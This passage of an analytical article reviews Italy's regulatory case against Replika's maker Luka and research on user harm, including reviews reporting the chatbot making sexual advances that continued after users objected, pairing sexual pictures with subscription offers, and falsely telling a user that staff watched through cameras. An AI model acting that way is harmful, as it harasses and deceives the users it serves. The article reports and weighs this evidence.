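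The claim that Italy forced Luka to remove ERP is therefore wrong. But the order, or the bad publicity around it, quite plausibly sped up a decision that Luka was already considering. Messages between Luka's managers from late January would probably settle the question, but none are public.

### From the 2023 conditions to the fine

After a hearing on 31 May 2023, Luka promised the Garante that users in Italy would have no sexual conversations once the service reopened. It proposed a free version and a paid version with romantic but not sexual content, and argued that payment cards would provide an extra age check.

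On 22 June the Garante suspended its order on six conditions. Luka had to:

- show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they registered;
- put an age gate on every registration page;
- impose a waiting period, so that a child it had turned away could not simply enter another date of birth;
- give users an easy way to exercise their data rights;
- submit a plan for keeping out people under 18;
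- submit a plan for letting users report inappropriate replies.

None of these conditions banned erotic chat between adults and the chatbot. Luka itself proposed the ban for Italy. In July the company told the Garante that it had met all six conditions, with a 24-hour waiting period.

The Garante opened formal proceedings in February 2024. Luka did not send a defence or ask for a hearing. In its decision of 10 April 2025, the Garante judged the service as it stood on 2 February 2023, but also checked what Luka had fixed since then.

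| Issue | GDPR articles | Finding for 2 February 2023 | Position in April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawful basis for using data | 5(1)(a), 6 | Infringement | Corrected in the privacy policy |
| Information given to users | 5(1)(a), 12, 13 | Infringement | Still deficient; policy only in English |
| Age checks | 5(1)(c), 24, 25(1) | Infringement | Still deficient |
| Children's consent | 6, 7, 8 | Not established | No order |

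By 2024, the case no longer included Article 9, which covers sensitive data. Luka had argued that users who volunteered such data in chat were giving explicit consent, and the Garante did not decide whether that was right.

The clearest factual dispute was over age checks. Kuyda had said on the podcast that the app was "always age-gated", and in May 2023 Luka told the Garante that the mobile app had blocked under-18s even before the order. The Garante found instead that Luka had introduced age checks only after the regulator intervened. Luka also said that it kept all adult content behind a paywall, out of children's reach, but Cole's test of a free account contradicts that.

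The new checks were easy to defeat. A child who had lied about their age could later enter their true date of birth in their profile and keep using the app. Someone the age gate had rejected could avoid the waiting period by opening a private browser window and giving a different email address, even a fake one. The promised language analysis reacted only when users clearly stated that they were under 18, and then it just asked them to confirm that they were adults.

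The Garante dropped the charge about children's consent because it accepted that Luka did not offer Replika to minors. This is a strange conclusion, since the Garante had noted in its 2023 order that the terms of service allowed 13- to 17-year-olds to use Replika with a parent's permission.

The Garante found that Luka had exposed children to a risk and had handled personal data unlawfully. It did not investigate whether Replika had damaged anyone's mental health, and users' grief after Luka introduced the filters was not part of the case. The Garante did refer to cases of self-harm linked to "the chatbot" that foreign media had reported and that had come before judicial authorities, but it did not identify them or explain how it had assessed them. The best-known cases of that kind involved Chai and Character.AI, not Replika.

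The published decision leaves out the size of the penalty, which the Garante's press release *AI* of 19 May 2025 gives as €5 million. The Garante also gave Luka 30 days to correct the privacy policy and age checks, and opened a second investigation into how the company had trained its model. For that investigation, the Garante asked Luka about the kinds of data it used, its risk assessments and any steps it had taken to make the data anonymous.

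### The appeal and action in other countries

Luka challenged the decision in court. The Garante's website lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling appears to have become public by early December 2026.

Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in an EU country deals mainly with the regulator there. Luka had told the Garante in 2023 that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, where staff helped make decisions about the language models. If that was true, the Dutch authority should have led the case. The Garante dismissed the claim because Luka had not named the Dutch company or sent any document showing that it existed. Luka's terms of service described a Delaware company operating in San Francisco.

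OpenAI has since won a jurisdictional challenge to an order that the Garante issued in November 2024 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court annulled the whole order without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). The ruling may encourage Luka, but it does not decide Luka's case, which will depend partly on whether the company can now produce the evidence it failed to give the Garante.

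The legal record on Luka outside Italy is limited. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes legal pressure on companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, including a 67-page complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Anyone can send the agency a complaint, and it doesn't have to act on it. Mills nevertheless says that the complaint, the Italian fine and the settlement of five wrongful-death cases establish "concrete legal liability".

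Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey of US court records published by the app maker Veisund, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. The main cases Moen covers are against Character.AI and OpenAI, not Luka.

More lawsuits over companion apps are likely because California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, now lets individuals sue without waiting for a regulator. In a later interview with Rödder in *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, Kuyda argued that industry standards, rather than lawmakers, should guide how such apps develop.

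## What studies of reviews, forum posts and users found

Neither the reporters nor the Garante measured how many users Replika had harmed. Academic researchers have since analysed thousands of reviews and forum posts and surveyed users. Their findings strongly support Motherboard's January article. The findings also confirm that many people online reacted to the February 2023 change with grief, but they show much less about users who did not post.

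### Harassment complaints in Google Play reviews

Samantha Cole had found dozens of complaints, at first in Apple's store. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, found 800 in Google's. They began with 154,315 English-language reviews from the US version of the store, dating from September 2017 to October 2023, and narrowed them down in four steps:

1. They removed 51,730 reviews that were either too short to give any context (under six tokens) or too long to process cheaply (over 68).
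2. They used sentiment-analysis software to pick out the negative reviews, which left 35,105.
3. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, look for complaints of sexual harassment by the app. It flagged 1,040.
4. Human annotators read those 1,040 and rejected 240 as false positives.

Dividing 800 by the 154,315 reviews gives about 0.5%, but the true share of users who received unwanted advances could be well above 0.5% or below it. Most users of an app never write a review, and those who do may be unusually angry or pleased. The count of 800 is also incomplete. The length limit probably removed some of the most detailed accounts, and the sentiment filter would have missed complaints in otherwise friendly reviews. Apart from a test sample of 500, the annotators did not check the reviews that GPT-3.5 had passed over.

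The researchers sorted the complaints into categories, and one review could belong to several.

| What the reviewer described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harassment, with too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |
| Advances that continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual pictures, or requests for the user's own | 106 | 13.2% |
| Sexual or romantic approaches followed by a subscription offer | 93 | 11.6% |
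| Failure of downvotes, "stop" commands or relationship settings | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing roleplay | 23 | 2.9% |

Reviews in several of these categories strengthen claims for which Cole had little evidence. She cited one reviewer who claimed to be a minor, whereas Namvarpour and colleagues found 21, including one who claimed to be in elementary school. Nobody verified their ages, but 21 reviews are much harder to dismiss than one. Cole had also seen the "friend" setting fail on her own account, and one reviewer reported receiving advances after choosing "brother" specifically to prevent them.

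Some of Cole's interviewees had suspected that the advances were a sales technique. Reviewers described receiving a blurred sexual picture and then an offer to subscribe, in one case after about six messages. Somebody at Luka had to build the blurred picture and the payment prompt, so the reviews are good evidence that the company used sexual content to sell subscriptions. They do not show that it trained the model to flirt, because a language model can start flirting without anyone intending it to.

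Harassment complaints never made up more than 2.97% of a month's reviews. The paper dates that peak to December 2023, which must be a misprint because the data end in October 2023. Its timeline puts the peak in December 2022, when Luka introduced erotic selfies for male avatars. An earlier surge came around September 2022, when avatars began sending selfies. The complaints peaked before Cole's article, so her coverage cannot have prompted that peak. Luka's sexual advertisements also appeared in this period, and the reviews cannot be used to separate their effect from that of the selfies.

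After the February 2023 change, the share of reviews complaining of harassment fell. The researchers plausibly credit Luka's restrictions, but a wave of angry reviews about the loss of ERP would also have lowered the share, even if just as many people were complaining of harassment.

The researchers had no chat logs, so they could not check what the chatbot had written. Some reviewers drew the wrong conclusions from its messages. One believed employees in India were watching users through their cameras, apparently because the chatbot had said so. The reviews are strong evidence that many people felt harassed, but weaker evidence of exactly what was said.

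### Grief on Reddit after the February 2023 change

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, by De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), is the most detailed research on the aftermath. Their May 2025 draft combines surveys, experiments and an analysis of Reddit posts. In 2026 the same four authors published *Mourning the loss of AI companions* in Nature Human Behaviour, apparently the final version of this work.

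In the first survey, 101 users from Replika subreddits rated their relationships with various people and products. On average, they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend and were more satisfied with the relationship. Only close family members scored higher. This supports Motherboard's claim that some users were deeply attached, but the sample was far from typical. Monthly subscribers made up 72% of respondents, and as a group the respondents felt about as close to colleagues as to apps and brands.

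The second survey asked 120 users to imagine that their Replika, their pet and several favourite products no longer existed. Replika averaged 64 on a 100-point scale of expected mourning, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Users expected to be just as disappointed to lose a favourite app or car as to lose Replika, but they expected to mourn Replika more. Kuyda helped the researchers post this survey in the company's official forums, where users who had left in anger were less likely to see it. People also often misjudge how they would feel after a loss.

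To look for evidence of an actual loss, the researchers collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 users wrote in January and February 2023, from every subreddit with "replika" in its name. They used software to classify each post as positive, negative or neutral. The shares in the last two rows are calculated from their daily averages.

| Reddit posts per day | Before 3 February | From 3 February |
| --- | --- | --- |
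| All posts | 93.09 | 373.88 |
| Negative | 22.88 | 140.88 |
| Positive | 24.00 | 60.12 |
| Negative share | 24.6% | 37.7% |
| Positive share | 25.8% | 16.1% |

Negative posts increased sixfold, but people were also posting four times as much overall. The negative share rose by 13 percentage points, a large increase but much less dramatic than the rise in the raw count. After the change, the software still classified more than 60% of posts as neutral or positive. Some of the apparently positive posts were jokes, irony or fond memories of the old Replika.

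Two comparisons help to rule out other explanations. To check whether forum moods worsen every February, the researchers looked at the same weeks of 2022, when the negative share barely changed. To check whether users complain after any update, they looked at "Ask Replika", a feature that Luka launched in June 2023. The negative share fell slightly after that launch.

Neither comparison separates the effect of the filters from that of other events in February 2023, when Luka was also changing its models, the press was covering the app, and the company was leaving users to guess what was going on. The researchers treat 3 February as the date of the update, though they note that Luka may have adjusted the filters several times afterwards. An error of a few days would put some posts in the wrong group, but it could hardly produce a jump this large.

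The evidence on mental health is weaker. The researchers searched for phrases such as "PTSD", "I want to die" and "I feel alone". Matching posts rose from 4 to 63 after the change, or from 0.13% of all posts to 0.65%. The researchers also read 100 posts about serious mental health effects and judged that 34 explicitly mentioned a struggle, with 32 blaming changes in Replika. The phrase search had found only 67 posts, so at least 33 of the 100 must have been chosen some other way, which the draft's main text does not explain.

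Posts like these show only what people chose to write in public. Someone who posted ten times is counted ten times, and some people may have posted for the first time because they were upset. Nobody gave the same users a clinical questionnaire before and after the change. The study confirms Motherboard's report of widespread distress on the forums, but it cannot show how many users became ill or how long their distress lasted. Anger about money was also far more common than language about mental illness, with posts containing the word "refund" rising from 3 to 321.

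### Experiments on changing a companion

De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit data cannot establish cause. They therefore tested whether identity discontinuity explains the grief in experiments where users of various companion apps imagined an update to their own companion.

In one experiment, 320 users read either that their companion had turned cold and now rejected them or that it had not changed. Some also read that the company would let them go back to the old version. On a 100-point scale, mourning averaged 51 when the companion had turned cold and users could not go back, 39 when it had turned cold but they could, and 8 when it had not changed and no old version was mentioned.

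The option to go back removed a little over a quarter of the added mourning. If real users respond in the same way, Luka's offer to its legacy users would have reduced their grief but not ended it. The offer may have helped less than in the experiment, because Luka made it after weeks of distress rather than at once. Mentioning the old version to people whose companion had not changed doubled their mourning to 16. The researchers suggest that the offer made them suspect a hidden change.

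The other experiment, with 302 users, tested improvements. Mourning averaged 14 among users who imagined no change, 21 among those whose companion had become better at understanding language, and 40 among those who read that their companion could now talk to thousands more people and was in love with over 600 of them. Even the language upgrade made users much more likely to feel that their companion was no longer the same. Luka's new models might therefore have caused some users to feel a loss in February 2023, even if the models were technically better and the filters never affected those users.

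In both experiments, people who felt that the companion had lost its identity also tended to mourn it more. The researchers conclude that the sense of lost identity led to the mourning. The imagined updates increased both, but people answered the two sets of questions on the same page, so the order is an assumption. Imagining a cold companion is also easier than being rejected by one after three years together.

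### Dependence and benefits

In 2022, before Motherboard wrote about emotional dependence on Replika, Linnea Laestadius and colleagues described the mental health harms it can cause in *Too Human and Not Human Enough*. De Freitas and colleagues cite that paper for the concern that dependent users may become lonelier, more anxious or more depressed if their companion disappears or changes. A few months after the paper came out, users reported much the same.

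De Freitas and his co-authors nevertheless call this earlier research "purely anecdotal". Their main objection is that people with existing mental health problems may be more likely to use such apps, so a study of troubled users cannot show that the app caused their troubles. The objection is sound, but detailed accounts can still show how dependence develops, even when they cannot show how common it is. It is also hard to tell from De Freitas's own Reddit analysis who was already unwell.

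In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues studied 111 posts and 4,401 comments from the main Replika subreddit, drawn at random from a collection of top posts from 2023 and new posts from 2024. By then, users had coined the name "Post Update Blues" for the period after an update when a Replika seemed hostile or forgetful or "broke up" with its user. Some called themselves Luka's "test bunnies". So identity discontinuity did not end when Luka restored the old version for legacy users. The researchers do not report how many posts described it, and half of their source material was the posts that had attracted the most interest, which would favour strong feelings.

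The same forum contained plenty of praise. Users described their Replikas as a comfort in hard times, and one said talking to the chatbot had made it easier to be open with other people. Cole likewise found that most of the regular users she interviewed valued the app.

The best-known evidence of benefit is a survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, published in 2024, of 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for at least a month. 404 Media reported that 30 of the students, about 3%, said without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Almost all the students were lonely, and nearly half were severely lonely.

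Those 30 statements deserve to be taken seriously, particularly because the survey had not asked about the subject. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show what those students would have done without the app. It also recruited from a list of app users. People who had deleted Replika after a bad experience were less likely to take part, and anyone who had died could not, so the survey was likely to miss people the app had failed.

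Cole's complaint that the paper overlooked users' reports of harm is partly fair. The researchers collected their data in late 2021, so they could not have measured the effects of the 2023 change, but they published almost a year after it and could have discussed it. Luka was already using the results to promote the app. When someone apparently representing the company announced the study on Reddit, one user replied that Replika might have been helpful in 2021 but had since become "mentally and emotionally abusive". Two participants had also reported discomfort with Replika's sexual conversations in 2021.

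More recent research also finds both help and harm. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes a study that combined social media data with users' own accounts. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that users said companions gave them emotional validation and a chance to rehearse social situations, but that several signs of distress increased in their posts. Companions may comfort users in the short term and still leave them worse off later.

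Researchers still disagree about how closely "dependence" resembles an addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reported on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that people form meaningful bonds with these machines, but found that the studies did not demonstrate either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

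### GPT-4o and other lost companions

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older GPT-4o. Users protested in much the same way as Replika's users had, although ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant rather than a companion app. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, the company brought GPT-4o back as an option.

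Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described practical reliance on it, for example in creative work. Some posts did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few very active people could have strongly affected these figures. Many objected mainly to having no choice, as Replika subscribers had when Luka removed ERP without warning.

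A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), also found that the movement had several concerns. Its percentages imply about 57,000 classifiable posts. Users' experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI together accounted for 30%, organising the campaign for 11%, and users' rights and AI governance for about 10%. The grief extended beyond English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning over the loss of a model that had felt "like a friend of my heart".

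Users commonly complained that GPT-4o's successors were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and found that the models' empathy had not changed. Users may have been reacting to differences in style that a measure of empathy would miss, or to knowing that the model was different. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that users also noticed their companions' personalities drifting when the model version had stayed the same. The feeling that a companion is no longer the same is therefore poor evidence of how much the software changed, though the distress is genuine.

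Research on other services suggests that offering users the old version back may not be a simple solution. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), based on posts from several companion communities, found that users who thought a change was reversible could get stuck repeatedly trying to fix their companion. People who had chosen to end the relationship themselves showed more signs of closure. Users of the companion app Soulmate had about a week's notice before it shut down. According to Do and colleagues, many of the 58 users whom the researcher Jaime Banks surveyed still described the loss as a death and tried to recreate their companion elsewhere.

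Do and colleagues also made the broadest comparison so far. They identified 30 disruptions on 19 platforms, starting with Replika's removal of ERP, and analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from around the time of 19 of the disruptions. They used software to look for signs of distress and compared the trends with those in three unrelated forums. After an average disruption, the odds that a post contained signs of anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it contained suicidal language rose by about 11%. The estimate for suicidal language is uncertain enough that there may have been no increase.

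The rise in suicidal language was larger when a company had removed something users relied on to sustain the relationship, as Luka had. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no practical help with the transition, such as refunds or access to the old version. Signs of stress faded over the following days, which suggests that much of the reaction was short-lived, though the researchers followed each forum for only two weeks. They generally left out changes that had drawn no visible complaints, unless users had lost their companion altogether, so their averages probably overstate the effect of a typical update.
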